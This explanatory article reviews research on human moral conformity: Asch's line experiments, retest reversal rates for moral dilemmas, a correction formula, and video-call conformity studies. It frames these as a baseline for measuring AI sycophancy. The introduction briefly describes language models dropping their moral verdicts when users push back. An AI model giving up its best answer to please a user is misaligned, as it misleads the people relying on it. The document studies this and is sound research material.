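# How far people change their moral judgments under social pressure, and whether the findings can serve as a baseline for AI models

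## What moral conformity is and how Asch's method measures it

Moral conformity is a shift in someone's stated moral judgment towards other people's, caused by learning what those people think. Someone who calls a lie acceptable, then condemns it after hearing four friends do so, has conformed, whether or not they believe their new answer. Social psychologists have measured conformity in the laboratory since the mid-twentieth century, on matters of both fact and opinion.

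Their measurements can also help show how serious it is when a language model drops a moral verdict because a user objects, since they record how often people give way. Researchers call the user's objection pushback, and they call a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of its own best answer sycophancy. The best-known figure for people is "about one third", which goes back to Asch (1956). *Studies of Independence and Conformity* reports his experiment, in which 123 male college students judged the lengths of lines. Whether that figure can be compared with a rate for models, or for moral judgments of any kind, depends on what the one third is a fraction of.

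### The line experiment

Another student recruited each participant by telling him that an experiment in visual discrimination needed one more person. He found a group already waiting, and everyone sat in two rows in a classroom. The others, usually seven to nine people, were actors, called confederates, who posed as fellow participants and gave scripted answers. They left him the next-to-last seat in the order of answering so that he would hear all but one of their answers before giving his own.

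The experimenter stood two cards on the ledge of the blackboard. One had a single line, and the other had three lines, numbered 1 to 3, one of which matched the single line in length. Each person in turn called out a number. The session had 18 of these comparisons and took about 20 minutes. On six neutral trials, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly, which made them look trustworthy. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, off by at least three quarters of an inch. Asch had told them to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue, look straight at the participant or act surprised at his answers. The pressure was therefore quite mild in tone and consisted of the participant's peers unanimously disagreeing with him aloud.

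Another 37 students wrote down their judgments of the same lines without hearing anyone else's. They made three errors on the critical comparisons, a rate of 0.7%, and 35 of them made none. Participants who heard the group answer incorrectly got 36.8% of the critical answers wrong. On the neutral trials, where the group was right, they made three errors in 738 judgments. Asch's method depends on attributing every error to the majority, which he could do because people made so few errors without a wrong majority.

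Some participants gave wrong answers that moved only partway toward the group's. When the confederates chose the most extreme line, about a fifth of the participants' errors were choices of the other wrong line, which was closer to the correct length. All but one of these 50 errors came from trials where that line's length was between the correct answer and the group's answer. Asch interpreted them as compromises and counted them as errors.

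The 36.8% is a share of answers on critical trials, pooled over everybody. It is not a share of people, although Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, remark that the statistic is often misread. Individuals varied enormously. Twenty-nine of the 123 never erred, six erred on all twelve critical trials, and the median participant erred on three. "A third of people conform" is simply false of these data. "Three quarters of people conform" is true if one lapse in twelve is enough. (Secondary accounts do not even agree on the percentage: Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, in *Conformity*, give it as 32%.)

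Participants also settled early on whether to go along with the group. Of those who ever did, more than half had done so by the second critical trial, and only 7% first did so in the second half of the session. One student's twelve answers are therefore closer to a single decision than to twelve separate ones, so a percentage of answers rests on less independent evidence than the number of answers suggests.

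### How well the figure has held up

In 2021 Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants, one at a time, each among five confederates. The participant answered fifth of six, and six of the ten comparisons were critical. The error rate was 33%. For a random half of the participants the experimenters added one Swiss franc for every correct answer, and in that half the rate was 25%. There was no group that judged alone, and Franzen and Mader had made six of the comparisons deliberately hard, so some of these errors may be honest misjudgments. But almost nobody erred when the confederates were right. (They too stumble over the statistic at one point, writing that about one third of Asch's subjects were susceptible to pressure.)

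*Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović, 2019) reports that participants followed the majority on 35.4% of critical trials, but its own counts, 303 conforming answers out of 912, give 33.2%. In the condition most like Asch's, where nobody mentioned ethnicity, the rate was 35.3%. Although ethnicity has no bearing on the length of a line, Bosniak students conformed on 52.3% of critical trials when the experimenter presented the confederates as fellow Bosniaks, and on 15.8% when he presented the same confederates as Serbs. The average also hides a split even sharper than Asch's, since 31 of the 76 students in the analysis never conformed and 14 conformed every time.

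Error rates on the line task vary too widely to suggest a constant of human nature, despite the two close matches to Asch's result. Bond and Smith pooled 133 experiments with the task, covering 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, and single experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Experiments that used Asch's exact lines and live confederates averaged 25%, well under his own result. American rates had fallen since the 1950s, and rates were higher in countries that surveys of values class as collectivist, meaning that people there tend to put the group's goals before their own. At the bottom of the range, students in a British replication by Perrin and Spencer conformed once in 396 trials, according to Ušto and colleagues.

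FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records only the Swiss and Bosnian studies and marks both as successes. That rating is fair as a judgment of whether the effect exists, but too generous as a guide to its size, which varies with the country, the decade, who the confederates are and, up to a point, how many there are. For students facing a unanimous group of their peers, "a quarter to a third of answers" is a safer summary than "a third".

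### Why people go along

An error on a critical trial shows that the group had an effect, but not what kind. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that most investigators had carelessly used the label "group" influence for many different things. The two kinds of influence in their title have been standard terms since. Informational influence means changing one's answer because one takes the others' answers as evidence. *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter on opentextbc.ca, gives the example of an airport passenger who trusts the crowd to lead the way to the baggage carousel. Normative influence means changing one's answer to win acceptance or to avoid standing out.

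Informational influence tends to produce private acceptance, meaning the person believes the new answer and will presumably give it again later in other company. Normative influence tends to produce public compliance, where the person says one thing but still thinks another. Bond and Smith think compliance is the main process in line experiments, because the lines are so easy to judge.

Asch interviewed his participants immediately afterwards and found both. One student, who erred ten times, insisted that accuracy had been his only concern. "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right," he said. Another, who went along only once, said he had wanted to conform and had "chickened out". A few seemed unaware that they had yielded. Some students came to believe that the group was right but kept reporting what they saw, because the experimenter had asked them to. Private belief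 can therefore change while the public answer stays the same, which makes it hard to infer one from the other.

Asch also tried to reduce the social pressure in a variation with 14 students, where the participant arrived "late" and wrote his answers down while the confederates called out theirs. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the original rate but still far above the 0.7% error rate among students who heard no group. These results can't establish that the drop was due to normative influence and the remaining errors to informational influence, because the sample is too small and the privacy was incomplete. All but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's. Bond and Smith also found no significant difference in the American experiments between answers the majority could hear and answers it could not, though few of the experiments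 in their collection hid the answer.

Paying people for accurate answers can help show why they conform. A reward gives people who see the right answer a reason to say it, but those who trust the group have no such reason and may rely on it even more. The Swiss drop from 33% to 25% suggests that some participants had been giving answers they knew to be wrong. Franzen and Mader also describe an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, with 90 participants, that used eyewitness identification instead of lines. A cash prize roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. We would expect this if people follow a group to avoid conflict when they can see the answer, and to get information when they can't. However, the samples were small, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results.

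### From lines to moral verdicts

Much of the research on moral judgment uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In a standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on a track. You are standing on a footbridge above the track, next to a very large stranger. If you push him off, he will die and his body will stop the trolley. May you push him? The utilitarian answer is yes, because one death is a better outcome than five. The deontological answer is no, because pushing him is forbidden whatever it would achieve.

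Suppose a woman says that pushing is wrong, hears five people say that it is right, and then agrees with them. An experimenter can't say whether she has made an error, because philosophers have defended both answers and there is no measurement that would settle the question. She may have given in to the group, or she may have noticed a consideration she had missed. Asch could count errors because his questions had known correct answers. Researchers studying moral judgments can count only changes, which are harder to attribute to the group than errors are.

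One way to detect moral conformity is to question the same people before and after they hear the group. The share of verdicts that switch is the raw change rate. Some would have switched anyway when asked a second time, so researchers must subtract the share that switches without pressure, called the retest reversal rate. The other way is to compare people who heard a group with different people who answered alone. The problem with this method is that some of those who side with the group would have agreed with it anyway.

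The same formula corrects for both problems. Let *p* be the share of people who switch, or who give the group's answer, under pressure, and let *b* be the same share without pressure. The corrected conformity rate is (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), which is the fraction of the verdicts open to change that the pressure itself changed. The correction hardly matters for Asch's lines, where *b* is 0.7% and the rate falls from 36.8% to 36.4%, but it can matter much more for opinions. Franzen and Mader describe a 1950s experiment in which Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of 50 people who believed that others had agreed. The 58% overstates the group's effect because about a fifth of people would have agreed anyway, while the 39-point difference understates it because pressure could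 not move those people toward agreement. Pressure moved roughly 48% of the remaining 81%.

Franzen and Mader report a conformity rate of 38% for political opinions and find it astonishing how close this is to the 33% for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 33% is the share of answers that were visibly wrong. For the 38%, the same participants answered five yes-or-no questions after hearing the confederates, who said yes to a given question in some groups and no in others. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed if the confederates had said yes, and 29% if they had said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Both sets of participants were under pressure, and without a third set answering alone there is no *b*, so nobody can tell how many in either set gave up a view they held. The questions also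 followed the line task, by which time each participant had already got into the habit of resisting or following these particular confederates.

The result is still evidence that people conform on matters of opinion. One of Asch's students, who had conformed on all twelve critical trials, thought he would have resisted the group on a political question, but the Swiss data give little support to that kind of confidence. The line experiments don't settle whether people conform more or less on moral judgments than on lines. In a variation with 18 students, Asch made the differences between the lines smaller, and errors rose from 26% at the largest difference to 57% at the smallest. If a moral dilemma is like a line that is hard to judge, people should conform more on it. But nearly everyone is unsure about a hard line, whereas people can disagree about the footbridge case even when each of them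 is certain.

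## How often people change a moral verdict when nobody presses them

Some people who call an act wrong one week will call it right the next, even though nobody has argued with them in between. The correction for ordinary inconsistency depends on an accurate estimate of how often this happens, which is called the retest reversal rate. Researchers have a fairly good estimate for sacrificial dilemmas, and less complete ones for other moral questions.

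### The same six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave an almost entirely British online sample the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death to save five people. Participants rated whether that person should do it, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories. They also excluded anyone who failed an attention check, a fake dilemma that ended with an instruction to pick a particular answer, because careless clicking looks the same as a change of mind. Of the 461 people who started, 288 remained.

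The second time, 49% of the ratings were different. About half of those changes were only in strength, such as from "definitely should not" to something milder. The retest reversal rate, meaning the share of ratings that crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the other way, was 14%. The average reversal covered 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale, so few of these can have been small shifts around the middle. The rate depended heavily on the dilemma.

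| Dilemma | Act that kills one person | Correlation | Any change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Flipping a switch to divert poison gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Shark | Making noise that attracts a shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | Cutting a fellow hostage's throat | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smothering a crying baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a man off a bridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
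| Transplant | Killing a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Average | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The reversals were spread across many participants. Forty-six per cent never reversed, 33% did so on one dilemma, 16% on two, and only about 5% on three or four. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on every dilemma, about 40% would never reverse and another 40% would do so once, which is fairly close to the observed figures. Asch's participants were much more sharply divided into those who yielded and those who didn't.

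The reversal rate for a yes-or-no question would probably be higher than 14%. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off "Neither", which a yes-or-no question doesn't offer. If half of those had switched sides instead, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that future studies use two options, partly because someone who answers 3 or 5 may be undecided.

### Whether people had reasons

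A reversal isn't necessarily a fault, because someone may have thought about the shark for a week and concluded that their first answer was wrong. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought participants back for a third session after another 6 to 8 days and analysed the answers of 241 of them. The reversal rate between the second and third sessions was 12%.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argued that a change of mind made for a reason should last. But people who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two sessions were more likely to reverse again, with odds about five times those of everyone else. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist, but their figures do not fully support this. Given the overall reversal rates, those odds imply that very roughly a third of the people who had crossed the midpoint crossed back, while about 9% of the others crossed it. (This estimate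 ignores their model's adjustments for differences between people and dilemmas.) So perhaps two thirds did not go back. If each person had a fixed leaning on each dilemma and every answer were a fresh random draw from it, about half of all reversals would be undone the next time, however strong the leanings were. A third is closer to a half than to zero, so most of the instability looks like noise, but some people may well have changed their minds for good.

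The other evidence that people reversed their verdicts for reasons is also weak. People who scored higher on a scale of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse. Measures of how much people enjoy thinking and how readily they check their first impulse had very small effects, in opposite directions. Nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, and 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. This group made 19% of the reversals, only slightly more than their share. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that such self-reports are unreliable, but if reasons had driven most of the reversals, we would expect this group to have made many more of them.

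They also checked whether people had simply become more confident by the second session. This doesn't seem to explain the changes, because only 45% of those that stayed on one side of the scale were towards the extreme. The remaining explanations they suggest are temporary influences, such as social conformity or being tired, drunk or next to a smelly bin in one session. The experimenter applied no pressure, but some participants had talked the dilemmas over with other people.

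### Correlations and reversal rates

Psychologists usually report stability as a test-retest correlation. It is 1 if the second set of answers lines up perfectly with the first, and 0 if the first set is no help in predicting the second. The correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, which a researcher needs to know before calling one person more utilitarian than another. It doesn't show how many people changed sides. Suppose nobody starts above 5 on the seven-point scale and every rating then rises by two points. The correlation is 1, yet everyone who first answered 3 now answers 5 and has reversed their verdict.

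The two measures also gave different results in the real data. The transplant case had the second-lowest correlation of the six dilemmas but the fewest reversals, probably because most people gave the same answer, near one end of the scale. When answers vary so little between people, a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation.

In an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe it, participants answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. Each person's average over the five dilemmas correlated at 0.66 between the two sessions, and Helzer and colleagues called the judgments "highly consistent". Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also got 0.66 and treat this as a replication, but their figure is the mean of six correlations for single dilemmas. Chance changes tend to cancel out in an average. A person who switches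 from yes to no on one dilemma and from no to yes on another has the same average as before, and so counts as perfectly stable. The match between the two figures is therefore partly a coincidence, and the earlier one can't be converted into a reversal rate.

Answers to sacrificial dilemmas, with a retest correlation of 0.66, appear about as stable as scores on moral questionnaires, even though the dilemmas were designed to be difficult. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about five areas of morality, such as fairness, loyalty and purity. In one retest, after about five weeks, the correlations for the five areas ran from 0.68 to 0.82, and in another, after a month, from 0.46 to 0.75. Two older instruments that measure how people reason about moral problems had retest correlations of 0.44 and 0.72.

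Fewer studies report reversal rates for questionnaires. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis that uses the same dilemma data, calculated some from a panel of 127 people who had rated the questionnaire's moral statements three times. Depending on the area of morality, 13% to 20% of answers switched between agreement and disagreement over about two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the year after that. These rates are surprisingly close to the 14% for dilemmas after one week. If people's moral views mainly drifted, a gap of years should produce far more reversals than a gap of days. Most reversals therefore seem to appear as soon as people are asked a second time. The comparison is only a loose one, because the statements differ from the dilemmas and the panel, as far as Rehren could tell, had no similar check for careless answers.

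Attitudes also tend to be more stable when people regard them as moral. In five studies covering 19 topics, Luttrell and Togans (2020) asked people for their attitudes twice, between two days and two months apart, and asked how far each attitude had a moral basis. In the first study, 454 students completed two surveys about alcohol, two months apart. Among those who saw their attitude as more moral than average, a one-point difference in the first survey predicted a 0.83-point difference in the second. Among those who saw it as less moral, the figure was 0.67. The effect was small and varied by topic, but in the four later studies it remained after controlling for other signs of a strong attitude, such as certainty. Few people can have had a settled conviction about diverting sharks, so the reversal rate may be lower on questions that people do have convictions about.

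### Clear cases and close calls

The best evidence on how difficulty matters comes from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which members of the public chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts in a different order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen, so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were typically about two days apart.

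When people judged the same pair of patients repeatedly, on average 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from that person's usual answer. The figure was lowest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and higher when the facts were more evenly balanced. People who took more facts into account were less consistent.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study that preceded this one, held up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second and larger of its two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants gave their usual answer at least about 99% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

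Misclicks can't explain much of this instability. After each choice, participants saw a window asking them to confirm it, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. On the divisive pairs, people spent an average of 11 to 14 seconds on answers that departed from their usual one, compared with 9 or 10 seconds on their usual answer. The instability was greatest when a participant's other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Apparently, these participants found the decision close and made it differently on different days.

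The kidney percentages measure how often people depart from their own usual answer, which can never exceed 50%, rather than how often they reverse a verdict between two askings. If each answer has an independent chance *d* of being a departure, two answers by the same person differ when exactly one is a departure, which happens with probability 2*d*(1 − *d*). The 6% to 20% that Keswani and colleagues report would then correspond to reversal rates of about 11% to 32%, or somewhat less if a few people account for most of the departures. By the same conversion, the results of Boerstler and colleagues come to roughly 1% or 2% for the clear cases and 21% to 24% for the divisive ones. The retest reversal rate for moral judgments therefore depends on the case, and researchers who study disagreement tend to choose cases where it is high.

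### Is this stable or unstable?

Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from evidence of this kind, partly because they are talking about different things. Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, argues that when people feel torn about a philosophical question, the same tension tends to appear across demographic groups and situations. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog gives the example of moral luck. Many of us think that a careless person who causes harm deserves a lot of blame, that an equally careless person who causes none deserves little, and that luck alone can't affect how much blame someone deserves. Each of these thoughts can be stable even though they can't all be true.

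Even this claim is disputed. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2023) called the account in an earlier paper by Knobe "seriously mistaken" and said it rested on a misleading picture of the research. They reviewed studies in which demographic groups differed. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that the differences exist but finds intuitions surprisingly robust across groups in the same studies.

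Settling the argument about groups wouldn't tell us how steady individuals are. Suppose 100 people split 50–50 on the footbridge case, and a week later seven have changed from yes to no and seven from no to yes. The split is still 50–50, so a researcher who compared only the totals would see no instability, although 14% of the people had reversed their verdicts. Knobe can therefore be right that patterns of intuition are stable even if many individual verdicts are not.

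Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think individual verdicts are too unstable for moral philosophers to rely on them as heavily as they do. Two incompatible verdicts on the same act can't both be correct, and without a reason for the change we can't tell which one to trust. In an earlier paper, *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), they tested the same people under different framings to study framing effects, where the wording or presentation of a case alters the verdict. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

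The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton, quoted in Rehren's thesis, is more relaxed. She wrote that she might be happy to accept that her moral judgments are off-track 20% of the time. Rehren answers that moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even war, and that nobody would tolerate such an error rate in science. He compares moral judgments to a box of 100 thermometers, 20 of which are faulty, and argues that you shouldn't trust one picked at random until you have checked it.

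The thermometer comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because we have some idea which judgments are unstable. The kidney studies found instability mostly in close calls, and almost none where one patient had a much stronger claim. Rehren is also wrong to infer from 10–20% of people reversing that 10–20% of judgments are unreliable. When someone reverses, at least one of their two answers is wrong, so a 14% reversal rate guarantees only that at least 7% of the answers are wrong. The true share could be far higher, since people can be consistently wrong. The findings suggest that most people's verdicts are stable on clear cases, but that on hard ones a single answer is weak evidence of what the person will say next week. One dilemma is therefore a poor basis for classifying someone as a utilitarian. The reversals matter less to conformity researchers, who can allow for them as long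 as someone has measured how often they happen.

### Subtracting the ordinary reversals

Suppose an experimenter asks people for a yes-or-no verdict, lets each of them hear a group that unanimously disagrees, and asks again. Let *f* be the raw change rate and *b* the retest reversal rate. Some share of the people, *c*, follow the group. The rest, 1 − *c*, take no notice of it and reverse at their ordinary rate. The share who switch is then

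*f* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*

The right-hand side can be rewritten as *b* + *c*(1 − *b*). Subtracting *b* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *b* gives

*c* = (*f* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This is the corrected conformity rate, the same formula as before with *f* in place of *p*.

In an invented experiment, 60 of 200 people switch after hearing the group, so *f* is 30%. In a second set of 200, who answer twice without hearing a group, 28 switch, so *b* is 14%. The corrected rate is 0.16 / 0.86, or about 19%. About 28 of the first 200 would have switched anyway, so the group moved about 32 of the 172 who would otherwise have kept their verdict, which is also 19%.

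The answer is sensitive to *b*. If *b* is 8%, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for the transplant case, the raw 30% becomes 24%, and if it is 20%, as they found for the gas case, the raw 30% becomes 12.5%. Because of sampling error, the 95% confidence interval around the 19% also runs from about 10% to 27%, even with 200 people in each set.

The assumptions we need depend on how we interpret *c*. To call it the share of people who follow groups, we must assume that followers are no more likely than anyone else to reverse when left alone. That is doubtful, because people who are unsure are probably both easier to sway and more likely to change their minds unprompted. In the extreme case, all 28 people who would have reversed anyway are also followers, and the true share of followers is the full 30%. It is safer to interpret *c* as the share of otherwise stable verdicts that the group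 changed. This requires only that the group never stops anyone from switching who would have switched alone. If disagreement makes a few people keep verdicts they would otherwise have changed, the formula gives too low a figure.

Both interpretations also require that *b* comes from people who started with the same verdict as the people being pressed. If 90 out of 100 people refuse to kill the transplant patient, ten accept the killing, and four from each side reverse within a week, the overall reversal rate is 8%, but the rate is about 4% among those who refused and 40% among those who accepted. An experimenter whose confederates all defend the killing should subtract 4%, because they are pressing the people who refused.

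Finally, the two sets of people must answer the same questions in the same format after the same delay. People who answer again ten minutes later can remember what they said and may repeat it just to be consistent, so a *b* measured over a week would probably be too high for them and would make the group look less influential than it was. A published retest rate is therefore a poor substitute for a control group within the conformity experiment. Language models can also contradict themselves without being pressed, so they need their own *b*.

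## Judging after a group has answered: rooms, video calls and virtual reality

Psychologists have adapted Asch's experiment to moral questions by having a participant judge a case after hearing everyone else in a group give the same verdict. Some researchers compared these participants with people who answered alone, which provides the *b* needed for the correction. Others questioned the same people before and after they heard the group, and counted every switch as conformity. Their results appear to differ widely, partly because they counted different things.

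### Three confederates in a room

Kundu and Cummins published an experiment of this kind in 2013. Alshaalan's (2022) doctoral thesis on moral conformity describes the procedure. Participants said aloud how permissible the actions in 12 moral dilemmas were, either alone or in a group with three confederates. The confederates called an action impermissible if most people in earlier research had thought it permissible, and vice versa. Participants' ratings moved towards the confederates' in both directions. The same happened on two further dilemmas that had divided people in earlier research.

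Having the confederates push in both directions was a good idea. If they had always called the actions permissible, participants might have become more lenient simply because they had company, regardless of what the confederates thought. Company alone can't make the same people more lenient on some dilemmas and stricter on others.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) describes the result as a "strong conformity effect" but lists only 33 participants, all students in the United States. If Kundu and Cummins divided them evenly, each condition had 16 or 17 people. With groups that small, a difference has to be about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any effect they detected would look strong. Participants also gave ratings rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so the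 shift can't be converted into a share of verdicts that the group changed.

### Four strangers on Zoom

A larger experiment used video calls. Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, recruited 120 adults in Poland through local newspapers and websites, excluding psychology students. Half of them joined a Zoom meeting with two women and two men who also seemed to be participants. The experimenter pretended to draw the answering order at random, but the real participant always answered fifth. The other half met the experimenter alone. Everyone had their cameras on and said aloud, yes or no, whether the proposed action in each of 12 dilemmas was acceptable.

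On eight of the dilemmas, the confederates unanimously gave the answer that had been less popular in earlier research. The other four were fillers, meant to make the confederates believable. The confederates disagreed on three of these, and on the fourth they all gave the obvious answer, that a boy shouldn't poison his grandmother as a prank. When the experimenters asked afterwards, none of the participants had guessed that the study was about conformity.

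The table shows the share of participants who said yes. The last column shows the corrected shift, which is the shift divided by the share of people who disagreed with the confederates when they answered alone.

| What "yes" accepts | Confederates | Yes, alone | Yes, after the group | *p* | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a colleague from killing a coma patient for his organs | No | 70% | 60% | .169 | 14% |
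| Stopping a police partner from torturing a suspected thief | No | 77% | 63% | .082 | 18% |
| Shooting a dying sailor so that the oxygen lasts for the rest | No | 68% | 57% | .129 | 16% |
| Breaking a boy's arm to stop his father's bomb | No | 78% | 62% | .037 | 21% |
| Stopping a waiter from accidentally poisoning a tyrant | Yes | 60% | 68% | .223 | 20% |
| Ending a woman's life-saving dialysis to spare two patients nausea | Yes | 5% | 23% | .004 | 19% |
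| Letting a pornographer exploit one's daughter to feed the family | Yes | 0% | 17% | .001 | 17% |
| Killing a healthy patient to save five others | Yes | 0% | 15% | .003 | 15% |

When the confederates said no, the share of participants saying yes fell by 10, 14, 11 and 16 points, an average of 12.75. An average of 73.25% had said yes when alone, so the group changed about 17% of the answers it could have changed (12.75 / 73.25). When the confederates said yes, the share saying yes rose by 8, 18, 17 and 15 points, an average of 14.5. An average of 83.75% had said no when alone, so the group again changed about 17% (14.5 / 83.75).

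Only four of the eight differences are statistically significant, even though Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues used one-sided tests, which are more lenient. The corrected rates run only from 14% to 21% across all eight dilemmas and are no higher as a set for the significant ones, so the results don't show that the group influenced people on only those four. The dilemmas differ in how many people say yes when alone, which affects whether a shift is significant. Nine or ten yeses stand out when nobody says yes alone, but when 70% do, a ten-point shift could easily be due to chance in who was assigned to which condition. The sample was large enough to reliably detect shifts of about 15 points, and half of the shifts were smaller.

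All eight differences also went in the predicted direction. If the confederates had no effect and each difference were equally likely to go either way, that would happen in one of every 256 experiments on average. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues also found significant evidence of conformity when they modelled all eight dilemmas together, an analysis they had not planned in advance (*p* = .004). The 17% figure is much less certain than the existence of the effect. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 10% to 25%, and the eight rates must agree so closely partly by luck, because rates from samples this small would normally vary more.

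The last two dilemmas in the table are the closest in this research to Asch's line task, because nobody who answered alone was willing to kill the healthy patient or to let his or her daughter be exploited. There is therefore no baseline rate of acceptance to subtract. After hearing four strangers accept these things, nine and ten people out of 60 accepted them too. (The published test results fit 60 people in each condition.) Those rates, 15% and 17%, are less than half of Asch's 36.8%. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues had expected more conformity than Asch found, reasoning that moral dilemmas are complex and people conform more on complex questions.

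They had also predicted that people would conform more on impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, than on personal ones, where you cause it yourself. They found no such difference. The corrected rates average 18% for the impersonal dilemmas (the first, second, fifth and sixth rows of the table) and 17% for the personal ones (the remaining rows).

### A problem with the labels

Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues describe the first four dilemmas as "deontological pressure" and the last four as "utilitarian pressure", and they call the share of people saying yes the proportion of utilitarian responses. Counting yes as utilitarian is right for the four personal dilemmas, where it means accepting a harm for a better outcome, but not for the impersonal ones.

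The paper's labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" do not fit several of its dilemmas. In one, a police officer's partner is torturing a suspect to find some stolen paintings, and participants judge whether it is acceptable to stop the partner. Answering yes upholds the rule against torture, yet the paper's table counts it as the utilitarian answer. The confederates answered no, which defends torture, and the paper calls this deontological pressure. The coma patient case has the same problem. In the tyrant case, the confederates said it was acceptable to prevent a killing that might have freed a country, and the paper calls this utilitarian pressure. The dialysis case fits neither label, because most rules forbid letting one woman die to spare two people two days of nausea, and doing so also has the worse outcome.

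The confederates actually opposed the harm in three dilemmas (the sailor, the bomb and the tyrant) and accepted it in the other five. Re-sorting the dilemmas this way gives corrected rates of about 19% towards opposing harm and 17% towards accepting it. This still supports the main conclusion that people followed the group in both directions. But readers should be careful about citing the experiment as evidence on utilitarian and deontological majorities, since half of its dilemmas don't test that.

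In the tyrant case, the confederates were supposed to take the unpopular side, but 60% of the people who answered alone agreed with them. Earlier respondents had evidently judged the case differently from this sample. Most participants in the group therefore heard four other people give the opinion they already held. Only the other 40% were under any pressure, and the correction allows for this.

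### Seventeen per cent of answers

Like Asch's 36.8%, the 17% is a share of answers, not of people. We can't tell from the published Zoom data whether a few participants followed the group nearly every time or most followed it once or twice. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues report that participants' inclination to say yes varied no more than expected by chance, but that doesn't measure how often each person followed the group. Someone who copied the confederates on all eight dilemmas would have said yes four times and no four times, so their inclination to say yes would have looked average.

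Conformity can look much more common when a study counts people who conformed at least once instead of counting answers. Suppose each participant had an independent 17% chance of being moved on each of eight dilemmas. The chance of never being moved would be 0.83 to the eighth power, or about 23%, so about 77% of people would conform at least once. That is close to Asch's "three quarters", even though the rate per answer is less than half of his. Capuano and Chekroun cite an experiment by Goodmon and colleagues in which 179 art students chose punishments for sexual harassment after a group had chosen unusually harsh or lenient ones, and 82.67% of the students conformed at least once. We can't tell whether this is a stronger effect than the Zoom result without knowing how many chances each student had to conform and how often students choose such punishments when alone.

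The Zoom study's findings have also been exaggerated. In a project summary published by NCN, Poland's national research funder, the researchers write that their earlier work showed that people "often change their moral judgments under group pressure". They did not observe anyone changing a judgment, because they never asked participants for one before the group spoke, and their paper suggests that future studies do so. "Often" is also too strong for about one answer in six.

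In *Online Moral Conformity Revisited*, Fedorov and Steshova (2025) repeated the video-call experiment in Russia with 104 people aged 18 to 28. They changed the situations to see whether the effect depended on particular dilemmas. The 15 they used included trolley-type cases, cases they class as factual, and some in the style of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who is known for stories about acts that seem disgusting but harm nobody. Again, participants who heard the confederates differed significantly from those who answered alone, under both consequentialist (their word for utilitarian) and deontological pressure. There was no significant difference between the trolley-type and factual cases.

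This makes it much less likely that the Polish result was a fluke or was specific to eight rather strange dilemmas. Samples from Poland and Russia are not enough to establish Fedorov and Steshova's claim that moral conformity is a stable phenomenon that "transcends cultural boundaries", especially as rates on the line task differ between countries by far more than 17 points. A statistically significant difference also does not show how large the effect is, so the result is better evidence that people conform on video calls than it is for any particular rate.

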